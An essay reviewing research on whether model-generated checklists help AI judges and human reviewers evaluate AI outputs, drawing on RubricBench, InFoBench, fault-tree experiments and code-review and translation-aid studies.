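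Furuhashi and colleagues examined 89 generated checklist items that had brought a model judge's scores closer to human scores. About 60% restated an important part of the request, and about 30% covered something important that the request had not mentioned. The first group would help a reviewer who has lost track of the instructions, and the second might help one who doesn't know the subject well.

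It is less clear how often reviewers forget requirements. A useful measure would be how often an expert in *InFoBench* gave an answer full marks and then failed it on an item, but Qin and colleagues compared the two methods only on agreement. If forgetting were the main problem, the items should have helped most on requests with many requirements, but kappa rose more on the easy requests (from 0.241 to 0.537) than on the hard ones (from 0.302 to 0.493). There were only 25 requests of each kind, so the difference between the two gains may be due to chance.

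Reminding reviewers what to check also doesn't guarantee that they'll answer correctly. Crowd workers who used the experts' checklist items reached the experts' majority verdict 90% of the time on easy requests and 81% on hard ones.

A generated list can also leave out requirements, as GPT-4o's lists did with some of the format items that experts had listed. A reviewer who trusts the list may be less likely to notice a fault than one who has to reread the request. The same risk arises when machines mark translation errors for reviewers.

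### A list for every task

The fourth premise is the easiest to support. Experts had to write and check all 2,250 items in *InFoBench* by hand. Furuhashi and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 22,985 items for their experiments, and anyone can generate more with Zhou and Tan's open-source library.

Some methods still depend on human preparation. For SummEval, Lee and colleagues wrote 15 starting questions, which GPT-4o expanded into a final list of 113. They say the time and effort needed for a new kind of task are hard to predict. Generating a checklist with a single prompt avoids this work, but it also removes the person who would have noticed that an item measures the wrong quality.

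Having people answer a checklist costs more than generating it. Qin and colleagues valued an expert's time at $59 an hour, so each extra minute of review costs about a dollar. They estimated that three experts cost $1,416 for 250 answers, while GPT-4 could apply the same items to those answers for $19.40. The low cost of generating checklists is therefore a stronger argument for using them with model judges than with human reviewers, because a checklist for people has to prevent enough mistakes to justify the time it takes.

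### Tests with model judges

Three larger studies tested checklists or item lists on model judges, not on human reviewers. Lee and colleagues used 12 models and mainly compared checklists with G-Eval, in which a model gives each quality a single score. They report that checklists raised average agreement between judges by 0.45. With all 12 judges together, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 on replies in conversations. Fleiss' kappa rose less, from 0.19 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.34 to 0.45 on replies.

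Some of the improvement came from having only two possible answers. When the researchers converted G-Eval's scores for the summaries into two categories, kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.28, still well below the checklists' 0.48. The checklists also increased the judges' agreement with human ratings, but by much less than their agreement with one another. On the summaries, the average rank correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.24 to 0.41, while GPT-4 Turbo, already one of the best judges, improved only from 0.51 to 0.52.

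Furuhashi and colleagues studied when a judge needs a checklist. They combined six ways of generating checklists with eight model judges, for 48 combinations per kind of task. Each judge first evaluated an answer, or a pair of answers, ten times without a checklist. In the selective condition, they applied a checklist only where those ten verdicts were inconsistent.

Selective use of checklists brought significant gains in 20 of the 48 cases when judges chose the better of two answers. Six of the eight judges were least accurate at this task when they never had a checklist. Selective use brought no significant gain in any case when judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, and every judge did worse with at least one type of generated checklist than with none.

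The human labels may explain part of the difference between the results for pairs of answers and those for single answers. Annotators agreed more than 90% of the time on the pairs. The scores for single answers came from the *InFoBench* experts, whose overall scores agreed poorly, and noisy labels can hide a real improvement. Selective use would also be sensible for human reviewers, since developers could provide the checklist only when two reviewers disagree, but Furuhashi and colleagues did not test that.

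In the RAND research report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for itemised judging. In one condition, the judge used a single rubric to give one score. In another, it answered one item at a time, and the researchers added up the results. They tested both on answers to 48 specialist biology questions and on records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. The table shows how far the judge's scores were from biologists' grades on average, as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better.

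| Model judge | Biology, single rubric | Biology, item list | DNA orders, single rubric | DNA orders, item list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On the biology answers, the list helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. On the DNA orders, it hurt all five. The confidence intervals overlap in every pair, so the individual differences are uncertain. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle several criteria at once.

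Experts wrote the criteria for the biology questions, so this part of the study tests itemised judging more than generated checklists. In another condition, closer to a generated checklist, a model broke an existing rubric into smaller weighted criteria, which judges used to grade school essays and to assess whether other models had complied with harmful requests. All five judges made larger errors with these criteria than with the original rubric. GPT-4.1's error rose only from 0.134 to 0.136 on the essays, but it more than doubled on the harmful requests, from 0.098 to 0.235.

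The favourable results would carry over to people only if human reviewers disagreed for the same reasons as models. Much of the gain in agreement came from models that used a five-point scale differently from one another, a problem that training or discussion may already have reduced among people. Reviewers would also have to answer the last item as carefully as the first, and base each answer on the text instead of their general impression. They would also have to resemble the weaker judge models, which tended to gain most. An experienced reviewer may already check most of what a list contains, much as GPT-4 Turbo seems to have done on the summaries.

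### People with and without a generated list

Very few trials have compared people with and without a generated checklist, and each human-reviewer study described so far lacks part of that comparison. *InFoBench* had no generated lists, and *RubricBench* had no unaided reviewers. Dev and colleagues had three non-experts grade the essays and three others grade the biology answers, all with the single rubric.

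Three people used the largely generated checklist from Lee and colleagues to score 20 SummEval summaries. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the original ratings, which other people had given without the checklist. The checklist therefore measured something close to what the original raters had judged, but the correlation can't show which set of scores was more accurate.

The three people also judged a larger set of 100 summaries, for relevance only, with a kappa of 0.53. Lee and colleagues describe this as high agreement, yet they cite a kappa of about 0.7 for SummEval's original human raters. The two figures come from different people giving different kinds of answer, so they don't show that the checklist reduced agreement. But if people can reach 0.7 with ordinary ratings, they have much less room to improve than the model judges, whose kappa on the same collection started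 at 0.19.

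## The case that a checklist helps only if its criteria are right

The argument for generated checklists assumes that the lists contain the right items. A second view holds that the choice of items matters more than anything else about a checklist. Reviewers who work through a list adopt its standard, so their verdicts get better or worse depending on its items. Those who apply a bad list more faithfully reach the wrong verdict more often.

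A simple model makes the claim precise. Suppose a reviewer lets the list decide a share $f$ of verdicts and judges the rest as they would without one. If $a_0$ is their unaided accuracy and $a_L$ is the accuracy of someone who follows the list exactly, then

$$\text{accuracy} = f\,a_L + (1 - f)\,a_0$$

as long as the two groups of outputs are equally difficult. The list helps only if $a_L$ is higher than $a_0$. If a reviewer is right 75% of the time unaided and the list alone would be right 60% of the time, following it for half the verdicts lowers their accuracy to 67.5%, and following it for all of them lowers it to 60%. The model leaves out any benefit from simply reading the output more slowly.

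### How RubricBench compares lists

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues built *RubricBench* to measure how much the choice of checklist items matters. It contains 1,147 pairs of AI answers, each labeled with the answer people preferred. The pairs come from existing public benchmarks and cover chat, instruction following, science and mathematics, code, and safety. The researchers selected hard cases, in which the request has subtle demands or the answers' surface features could mislead a judge.

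The annotators were nine experts, some practitioners in the relevant fields and others doctoral students in computer science or related subjects. For every pair of answers, they wrote a list of yes/no criteria, each testing one requirement. They based the criteria strictly on the request to avoid favouring either answer.

In the main comparison, model judges chose between the answers with no checklist, with a model-generated one, and with the experts' checklist. The table shows how often each judge picked the preferred answer.

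| Model judge | No list | Generated list | Human-written list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Two of the judges did worse than guessing without a list, which can happen when researchers select pairs for being misleading. The human-written lists beat the generated ones by 22 to 28 points. Only the source of the list changed, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the items in the generated lists and that the judges can apply good ones.

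The judges did not apply the checklists perfectly. In one case, the human-written checklist required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

### The same comparison with people

Zhou and colleagues also had two annotators with experience evaluating language models judge 100 random pairs from the benchmark, using the human-written lists in one condition and Gemini-generated lists in the other. Gemini judged under the same two conditions.

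| Judge | Human-written list | Generated list |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

The people were more accurate than Gemini with either kind of list, but their accuracy fell about as much with the worse list (31 points, against 29 for Gemini), so their own judgement did not make up for the poor items. With 100 pairs, a score of 61% has a margin of error of about ten points, so people with generated lists did little better than guessing. The gap between the two conditions is much too large to be explained by sampling chance.

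Still, two reviewers are a very small sample. Each judged under both conditions, so what they remembered from one could have affected the other. They also worked under the same rubric constraints as the model, which was told to base its evaluation only on the list. A reviewer free to overrule a bad item might have scored higher than 61%. The pairs were also deliberately misleading, so the same lists might do less harm in routine work.

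The biggest gap in the design is that nobody judged the pairs without a list. In the formula above, the study suggests that $a_L$ is about 0.61 for these generated lists, but gives no value for $a_0$. If the two annotators would have been right 55% of the time unaided, the generated lists helped them, and if they would have been right 75% of the time, the lists made them less accurate. The experiment shows that human-written rubrics beat generated ones for these people, but not that generated ones are worse than having no list.

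### How much the lists overlap

To see what was wrong with the generated lists, Zhou and colleagues matched their items against the experts'. Suppose the human list has $M$ items, of which $m$ have a match in the generated list, and the generated list has $K$ items, of which $u$ match nothing in the human list. Then

$$\text{rubric recall } R = \frac{m}{M}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate } H = \frac{u}{K}$$

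$$\text{structural } F_1 = \frac{2(1 - H)R}{(1 - H) + R}$$

These work like the measures that Dhole and Agichtein used, with $1 - H$ in place of precision, but the matching is stricter. Two items match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so a vaguer version of an expert's item doesn't count as a match.

An expert's checklist for the building manager's notice about the water supply might have four items: the day and times, the 80-word limit, advice to store water, and advice to close the taps. A generated checklist might have five: the day and times, the reason, the word limit, whether the notice covers what residents should do beforehand, and a polite tone. Only the day and times and the word limit match. Recall is 2/4, or 0.50. The hallucination rate is 3/5, or 0.60, so precision is 0.40 and structural $F_1$ is $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 / 0.9$, or about 0.44.

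None of the three "hallucinated" items is made up. The manager supplied the reason and asked for advice to residents, and a polite tone is reasonable to expect. The item on advice fails to match only because it is broader than the expert's two items on the subject. *RubricBench* therefore counts any item without an equivalent in the human list as a hallucination, even if the item is good.

Zhou and colleagues calculated these measures for five ways of generating a checklist. Three of them (TICK, RocketEval and CheckEval) appeared earlier. Auto-Rubric extracts general criteria from examples of people's preferences. The OpenRubric prompt has a model sort its items into hard constraints, core requirements, optional points and pitfalls.

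| Generator | Structural F1 | Hallucination rate | Recall | Average items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 38.3% | 54.1% | 35.4% | 4.4 |
| CheckEval | 38.2% | 68.7% | 53.8% | 14.6 |
| OpenRubric | 31.5% | 72.6% | 47.5% | 15.4 |
| Auto-Rubric | 28.3% | 76.2% | 40.4% | 13.2 |
| TICK | 24.8% | 74.1% | 26.3% | 6.3 |

The reported $F_1$ scores are slightly lower than the average recall and hallucination rates would give, probably because the researchers calculated a score for each request before averaging. CheckEval recovered the most human items, which the researchers attribute to its starting criteria being chosen by people. RocketEval added the fewest unmatched items, but its short lists missed almost two thirds of the experts' items. A model matched the items, and people who checked 200 generated items agreed with it 79% of the time, so small differences between generators mean little.

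A separate analysis suggests that most of the unmatched items were not useless. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary 732 generated items and 574 human-written ones were to the request. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented items, to 17.9% of the generated items and 10.1% of the human-written ones. The 17.9% is far below the hallucination rates of 54% to 76%. More of the generated items were rigid without being necessary (13.7%, against 8.4% of the human-written ones). Such items are the most likely to cause false fails, and over-strict items also caused trouble in the security task that Asgari and colleagues studied.

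Overlap with the experts' list is also a poor guide to accuracy. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, OpenRubric lists led to the preferred answer 58.1% of the time and RocketEval lists 56.6%, even though the RocketEval lists had the higher $F_1$. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a generator trained in two stages. The second stage made its items match the *RubricBench* experts' less precisely, but accuracy barely changed, going from 52.7% to 52.3% on chat and from 61.0% to 62.1% on instruction following. Dhole and Agichtein used retrieval to match expert rubrics more closely, but that is therefore not enough to show that a reviewer would judge better.

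### Two lists that favour the misleading answer

Some of the missing items matter a lot. One user in *RubricBench* asked for generic Java code to convert SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and wanted it to "handle all the cases". One answer offered a partial converter but claimed that it handled everything. The other correctly explained that covering every case was unrealistic and supplied code for a stated subset.

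The experts' list required an answer to acknowledge that supporting "all cases" was unrealistic, to define what the code supported and excluded, and to implement the supported part properly. The honest answer won under this list. The generated list required support for all cases, as the user had demanded, along with a particular software library and programming pattern that the user had not mentioned. The misleading answer passed these items, and the honest one failed for being incomplete.

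In the other case, a user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. One answer asked for the rate. The other assumed 3% and calculated a figure. The rate matters because a lump sum of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 over 30 years at 3% a year and to about 519,000 at 5%. The experts' items covered whether the answer identified the missing information, avoided calculating from guesses, and asked the user for what it needed. The generated items covered the arithmetic instead, so the answer that assumed 3% passed and the answer that asked for the rate failed because it gave no figure.

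A reviewer could check that arithmetic carefully, mark the item correctly and still choose the wrong answer. In both cases the model wrote its list as though the request made sense, and included no item for checking whether it did. An experienced programmer might notice the problem with the database request whatever the list contained, but someone who knows less about databases would have little reason to doubt such technical-looking items.

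The same failure is more serious when a model ought to refuse a request. One such request was for graphic, fetishistic detail about a real celebrity. Experts listed refusal as a criterion, while the generated checklist included a criterion for providing the details. Using checklists from three generation methods, Gemini 3 Flash picked the preferred answer on only 25% to 29% of the safety pairs, compared with about 90% using human-written checklists.

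### More computation did not help

A model that leaves out an important item by chance might include it in another draft. Zhou and colleagues therefore had models generate more rubrics for each request. GPT-4o mini's accuracy as a judge fell slightly, from 48.0% with four samples to 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at around 57%. Having a model refine its list repeatedly did no better. GPT-4o mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 46.4% and then 45.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%.

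Adding more human-written items did help. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with two items picked at random from the experts' list and 85.3% with eight. Even two expert items made this judge more accurate than a complete generated list did. If the same holds for people, a very short list from an expert would be quicker to use and more accurate than a long one from a model, but the study did not test this on human reviewers.

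### Generated lists compared with no list

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) goes further than *RubricBench* and argues that generated rubrics may be worse than no rubric. The evidence on this comes from model judges and is mixed.

In the original *RubricBench* results, all seven judges were more accurate with generated lists than with none, although five gained less than five points. Sun and colleagues later repeated the comparison with five judges and found no average benefit, with accuracy at 57.4% without a list and 57.3% with one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 56.5% to 64.4%, while GPT-4o mini fell from 56.1% to 51.8%. In the original study, GPT-4o mini's accuracy without a list was only 40.2%. The apparent value of a generated list therefore depends heavily on how well researchers get the judge to perform without one.

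Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of harm in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They used 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and a larger set of human preferences, PPE. They tested each judge without a rubric, with one written from the request alone, and with one written after the model had seen sample answers.

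| Judge and test | No rubric | From the request alone | After seeing sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 42.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 55.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% |

Rubrics written from the request alone lowered accuracy by at least ten points in every case. Adding sample answers recovered most of the lost accuracy, but only GPT-4o on JudgeBench was more accurate than with no rubric. Ties may explain part of the loss, because the judge prefers an answer only if its rubric score is higher, and two answers that both meet a set of general criteria score the same. A person faced with a tie could use their own judgment, so rubrics might reduce human reviewers' accuracy less.

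These results support the survey's warning about simple lists written without seeing any answers, but not about every generated list, and none of the results involved people.

### Later attempts to close the gap

Shen and colleagues also developed a more elaborate method that repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes those that overlap or favour a weaker model's answers. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 73.3%. But when Tkachenko and colleagues tried the method on *RubricBench* in October 2026, it reached only 58.7%. Their own pipeline, *Rubricon*, scored 59.8%, the highest of the six they compared. These figures leave out pairs whose answers had nearly equal scores, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-5.1 wrote the lists for both methods, and the strongest models available by the end of 2026 might do better.

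The shared bank of criteria that Sun and colleagues built came much closer, almost matching the experts' lists. It may have done well partly because it reflects these particular annotators' preferences. The bank draws on about 36,600 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, which is also one of the sources of *RubricBench*. Sun and colleagues removed examples that shared text with the benchmark, but the same preferences could remain in both.

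The bank has gaps like those in the two cases above. When a user pasted 29 numbers without explaining what they were for, the bank's criteria favoured a confident calculation over an answer that asked for clarification. The experts' list included an item on asking for missing context. When another user wanted a self-introduction polished, the bank's criteria favoured neatly formatted suggestions over the revised text itself, because no criterion covered whether the answer had done the task.

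Skalnes and colleagues had a model make small edits to its answers to health questions so that each answer passed every item on a generated list, then scored the edited answers with the physicians' list. With lists by Anthropic's Opus 5, the edits fixed a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that the answers had failed. Lists by two other models produced no significant gain. Edits that made the answers fail the generated lists had a much larger effect, causing the answers to fail 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously passed.

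A generated list may therefore be better at catching a clearly bad answer than at finding what is still wrong with a good one. Skalnes and colleagues had a model edit the answers to fix one failed item on the generated list at a time, and 82% to 87% of the fixes improved nothing on the physicians' list. A reviewer who rejects a decent answer over one such item will usually be rejecting it for something the physicians didn't ask for. A different model did the scoring, so this too is indirect evidence about people.

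### Whether the human list is the right one

Defenders of generated lists can reply that the human rubrics are only one of several defensible references. In the savings case, some people would rather get a rough estimate at a stated rate than be asked a question. Experts also differ when they write lists independently. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, the annotators' lists averaged 10.7 items, and any two lists for the same question differed by an average of 3.6 items.

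Human lists can also be too demanding. According to *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which tests generated rubrics for financial research, the expert rubrics in one benchmark include many unrequested facts. Sun and colleagues found similar faults in *RubricBench*. On a creative-writing request, the human list made the verdict depend on whether the answer named a specific breakfast item. On a request for a short email reply, it favoured a long answer that added unrequested topics over the concise one people had preferred.

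Their comparison also shows that two different lists can be about equally accurate overall. The bank and the experts' lists led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs. The bank was right on 152 of these and the experts' lists on 155. Both were wrong on another 42 pairs. Sun and colleagues attributed 18 of those errors to matters of taste, which no list could settle, and five to probable mistakes in the labels.

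This reply is a good reason to distrust recall and hallucination rates, which count every departure from the human list as a fault. It is weaker against the accuracy figures, which depend on which answer people preferred. A generated list could differ from the experts' on every item and still lead to the right choice. If the generated lists were just another reasonable standard, the two annotators should have scored much closer to 92% than 61% with them. Part of the difference could still reflect shared taste, since the people who wrote the human lists may value the same things as the people who chose the preferred answers.

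When several standards are defensible, reviewers who use different ones can also disagree in their scores. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that when model judges each wrote their own rubric, the rubrics were different but valid, and the average correlation between the judges' scores was only about 0.24. Sharing the rubric's structure increased agreement the most.

Even a single generator can produce different criteria for the same task. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compared three independently generated rubrics for each programming task. The rubrics were almost the same length, averaging just over ten criteria, but their content differed enough to change scores and rankings. On a sample of 400 code changes, switching rubrics moved a model judge's scores about four times as much as repeating the judgement with the same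 rubric. If developers generate a new list for each reviewer, two people may disagree about an output because their criteria differ. Giving everyone the same list removes that source of disagreement, even if the list is wrong.

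## The case that machine-made aids narrow what reviewers look for

On a third view, the main danger of generated checklists is that reviewers who are all given the same list also share its omissions. Reviewers check what a machine-made aid points to and search less for anything else, so they are more likely to miss a fault the aid leaves out than if they had no aid. This could happen even if every item on the list were correct.

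### Missing branches in a fault tree

The idea is older than language models. A fault tree is an engineering diagram of how a system could fail, with the failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied what happens when such a diagram omits some important causes, using the example of a car that fails to start.

In the experiment that *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes, college students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures had each cause. One group saw a tree with six main branches, while two other groups each saw a tree with only three of the six. Every tree also had a branch for "all other problems", and the instructions included a warning that the main categories probably didn't cover every possibility. The table shows the average share of failures that each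 group assigned to each branch.

| Cause | Full tree | Without starting system, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | | 
| Starting system | 19.5% | | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | |
| Mischief | 5.1% | | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
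| "All other" if students had fully allowed for the missing branches | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief. Among students whose tree lacked those branches, "all other problems" rose by only about 6, or 16% of the missing share. In the group without the battery, fuel and engine branches, it rose by 28% of the missing share. Both groups mostly gave more weight to the causes they were shown. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A reviewer with an incomplete checklist might likewise think an output is safer than it is.

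Experience reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. When professional mechanics saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief, they assigned 21.5% to "all other problems", but fully accounting for the missing branches would have required 44.1%. They recovered about 41% of the missing causes, compared with the students' 16%. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

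Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which problems belong under which branch, or trust that the tree includes everything important. The main reason was that people didn't think of the missing causes. If the same is true of checklists, warning reviewers not to trust a list would do little good, because they would still have to think of the missing items themselves.

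Like a pruned fault tree, a checklist names some ways an output could be bad without showing what its writer forgot. However, the students in the fault-tree experiments were estimating frequencies from general knowledge and had no car to inspect, whereas a reviewer can read the output and may notice a fault that no item mentions. The experiments show that people overlook gaps in a list, but not that a list makes them search less carefully.

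### Code review with a machine's comments

The difference matters because an omission can be either unhelpful or costly. Suppose a list covers a share $k$ of the faults in a set of outputs. If reviewers who use it catch a share $a$ of the covered faults and a share $b$ of the others, then

$$\text{share of faults caught} = k\,a + (1-k)\,b$$

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of all faults unaided, and a checklist raises this to 80% for the faults it covers. If they still catch 60% of the other faults, even a short checklist helps. If they catch only 40% of the others, the checklist has to cover more than half of all faults to help overall.

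*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of $b$ for one kind of aid. The researchers planted 48 faults in small Java and Python programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic bugs. Twenty-nine professional developers reviewed the programs under three conditions: with no aid, with a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4), or with a review that named every planted fault. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves, but had ChatGPT rephrase them and told the developers that a machine had produced them. The developers completed 24 reviews in each condition.

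| | No aid | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code that reviewers commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers given ChatGPT's review reported more issues, mainly because they kept most of the ones it had listed. The extra issues tended to be minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted faults an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional issues an average of 1.6. In one comment, ChatGPT suggested explaining some code that was already fairly clear. It also missed a serious bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

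The median developer found 50% of the planted faults both with and without ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT's reviews listed 42% of the faults on average, so if developers kept all of these, they found only about 14% of the rest. If they had found 50% of the rest, as unaided developers did across all the faults, they would have found about 71% overall.

This calculation probably exaggerates the harm, because it mixes a median with an average and because the faults ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people to find too. The experiment was also small. In the researchers' statistical model, ChatGPT's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted fault, but the margin of error runs from about halving the odds to about doubling them. The differences in time and confidence weren't significant either.

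The count of different lines is more direct evidence of narrowing. Individual reviews covered a similar amount of code in every condition, but developers given a machine-written review tended to comment on the same places it did, so as a group they covered less of the code. This is a particular problem for teams that rely on several reviewers to catch one another's oversights. If three people each have an independent 40% chance of noticing a fault, at least one of them will notice it 78% of the time. If an aid that omits the fault lowers each person's chance to 20%, that figure falls to 49%.

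How much this narrowing matters depends on how much the aid omits. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) compared GPT-4 Turbo's reviews with 447 comments by human reviewers on open-source projects. The model suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the people did but raised only 10% of the issues they did. In a sample of its other comments, about 40% were worthwhile. The study did not have reviewers use the model's comments, and newer models may omit less.

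### Machine-marked translation errors

Larger experiments in translation research give less support to the narrowing view. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested a method called ESA-AI, in which a GPT-4-based system marks possible errors in a translation. Professional translators then correct the marks, add any that are missing and score the translation from 0 to 100. The paper compared this with the same task without the machine's marks, on English-to-German translations.

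With the aid, the average number of marked errors per segment (usually about a sentence) rose from 0.5 to 1.6. Time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. Time per marked error therefore fell mostly because there were more marks, many of which the machine had supplied.

The translators marked no errors in 88% of the segments where the machine had marked none. They may have stopped looking when they saw that the machine had marked none, as the narrowing view predicts. Or the segments may have been good. The translators gave them an average score of 95, and Zouhar and colleagues take the result as a sign that the machine missed little. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how often unaided translators marked errors in the same segments.

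The check on translators' attention is a better test of narrowing. The researchers inserted nonsense into some translations and made sure that the machine's marks didn't cover it. One sentence about postponing a meeting, for example, ended with "squirrels are never". Translators with the aid marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without it. Narrowing would produce the opposite. However, translators with the aid scored the damaged version lower than the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% without the aid. Because the nonsense was so obvious, the test also provides little evidence about subtle faults, which a reviewer finds only by looking for them.

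*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar aid at Google with a more detailed scheme for classifying errors. Professional translators edited error marks from a machine, another translator or their own earlier work, without knowing which. For every 100 errors the machine had marked in Chinese-to-English translations, they kept or adjusted 71 and added 174, for a total of roughly 245. In English-to-German, they kept or adjusted 75 and added 202, for a total of roughly 277. Translators who started from scratch had found about 270 errors for every 100 the machine found, so the machine's marks don't seem to have made those who edited them search much less.

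The translators in the two studies differed in how thorough they were without help. In the ESA-AI study, unaided translators marked less than a third as many errors as the machine, so by their own standards they had little to add to its marks. The Google translators regularly did this kind of detailed marking and found far more errors than the machine did. An incomplete aid may therefore do less harm to reviewers who already have a thorough routine.

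Some people still accepted bad suggestions. When Riley and colleagues added false error marks to one document in each language pair, translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English and 25% in English-to-German. One translator left 79% unchanged. Most of the others removed nearly all the false marks, so an average can hide a few reviewers who rely heavily on the aid.

### Findings and questions

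ChatGPT's code reviews and the marks on translations are pre-filled judgements, which reviewers can copy instead of searching for problems themselves. A checklist of questions has no judgements to copy, but both kinds of aid can narrow a search in two other ways. Reviewers can spend so long checking what the aid mentions that they have little time for the rest, which could easily happen with a long checklist. They can also mistake the aid for a complete account of what might be wrong, as people did with the fault trees.

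A finding also points to a place, while a question usually describes a type of fault. A developer who reads a comment about line 40 looks there. A reviewer deciding whether every hotel review is one sentence long must look at all ten, and may notice that two of them are nearly identical. Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 85 developers and students in which existing review comments helped people find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Directing attention to a type of fault can therefore widen a search. But a question such as "Does the second paragraph give the correct date?" points to a place almost as precisely as a comment does. The same contrast exists outside AI evaluation, between cockpit checklists that complete themselves and security checklists that leave programmers to inspect the code.

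*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested AI-generated questions, although not as a checklist. The 108 participants answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. They answered each one alone, then saw an AI's suggested answer, and then saw it again with one of six aids. For 18 participants, the aid was a set of AI-generated questions that encouraged them to think critically about the suggestion.

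The suggestions had a strong effect. When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had initially got right. The questions did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.302), and their effect on engagement fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). Participants also rated the questions less easy and useful than a written explanation (3.9 versus 5.4). The paper's text reports that the questions significantly reduced trust in the AI, but the results table lists the supporting figure under a different aid, so the finding is unreliable.

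With only 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Participants saw the AI's answer before they saw any questions, so the study can't show how questions work on their own. It also didn't record whether people overlooked things that the questions left out. The results do suggest that questions help little once a reviewer has seen a machine's verdict, which is a reason not to show a checklist and a pre-filled judgement together.

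The evidence that machine-made aids narrow what reviewers look for is strongest for machine-written findings in code review, but it comes from one small experiment. For checklists, the evidence comes mainly from work on fault trees. Researchers could test checklists directly by planting faults in AI outputs, writing a checklist that covers only half of them, and comparing how often people with and without the checklist catch the other half.

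### An open final item or an unaided first pass

In the fault-tree experiments, people greatly underestimated what was missing, even though every tree had a branch for all other problems and the instructions said that the list was probably incomplete. This weakens the reply defenders of checklists can make that good design would restore the wider search, for example by ending every list with a similar open item, such as "Is anything else wrong with this output?"

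An open item might work better in a review, since the reviewer can go back to the output for ideas. But it is also the easiest to answer without any work. Asking reviewers to name the weakest passage that no other item covered would at least require them to look for one. That would no longer be a yes/no item, and someone would have to decide how the answer should affect the verdict.

Reviewers could instead record their own findings before they see the aid. Tufano and colleagues recommend this for code review so that the machine's comments can't bias the developer's own. They did not test it, but they expect it to improve coverage without saving time.

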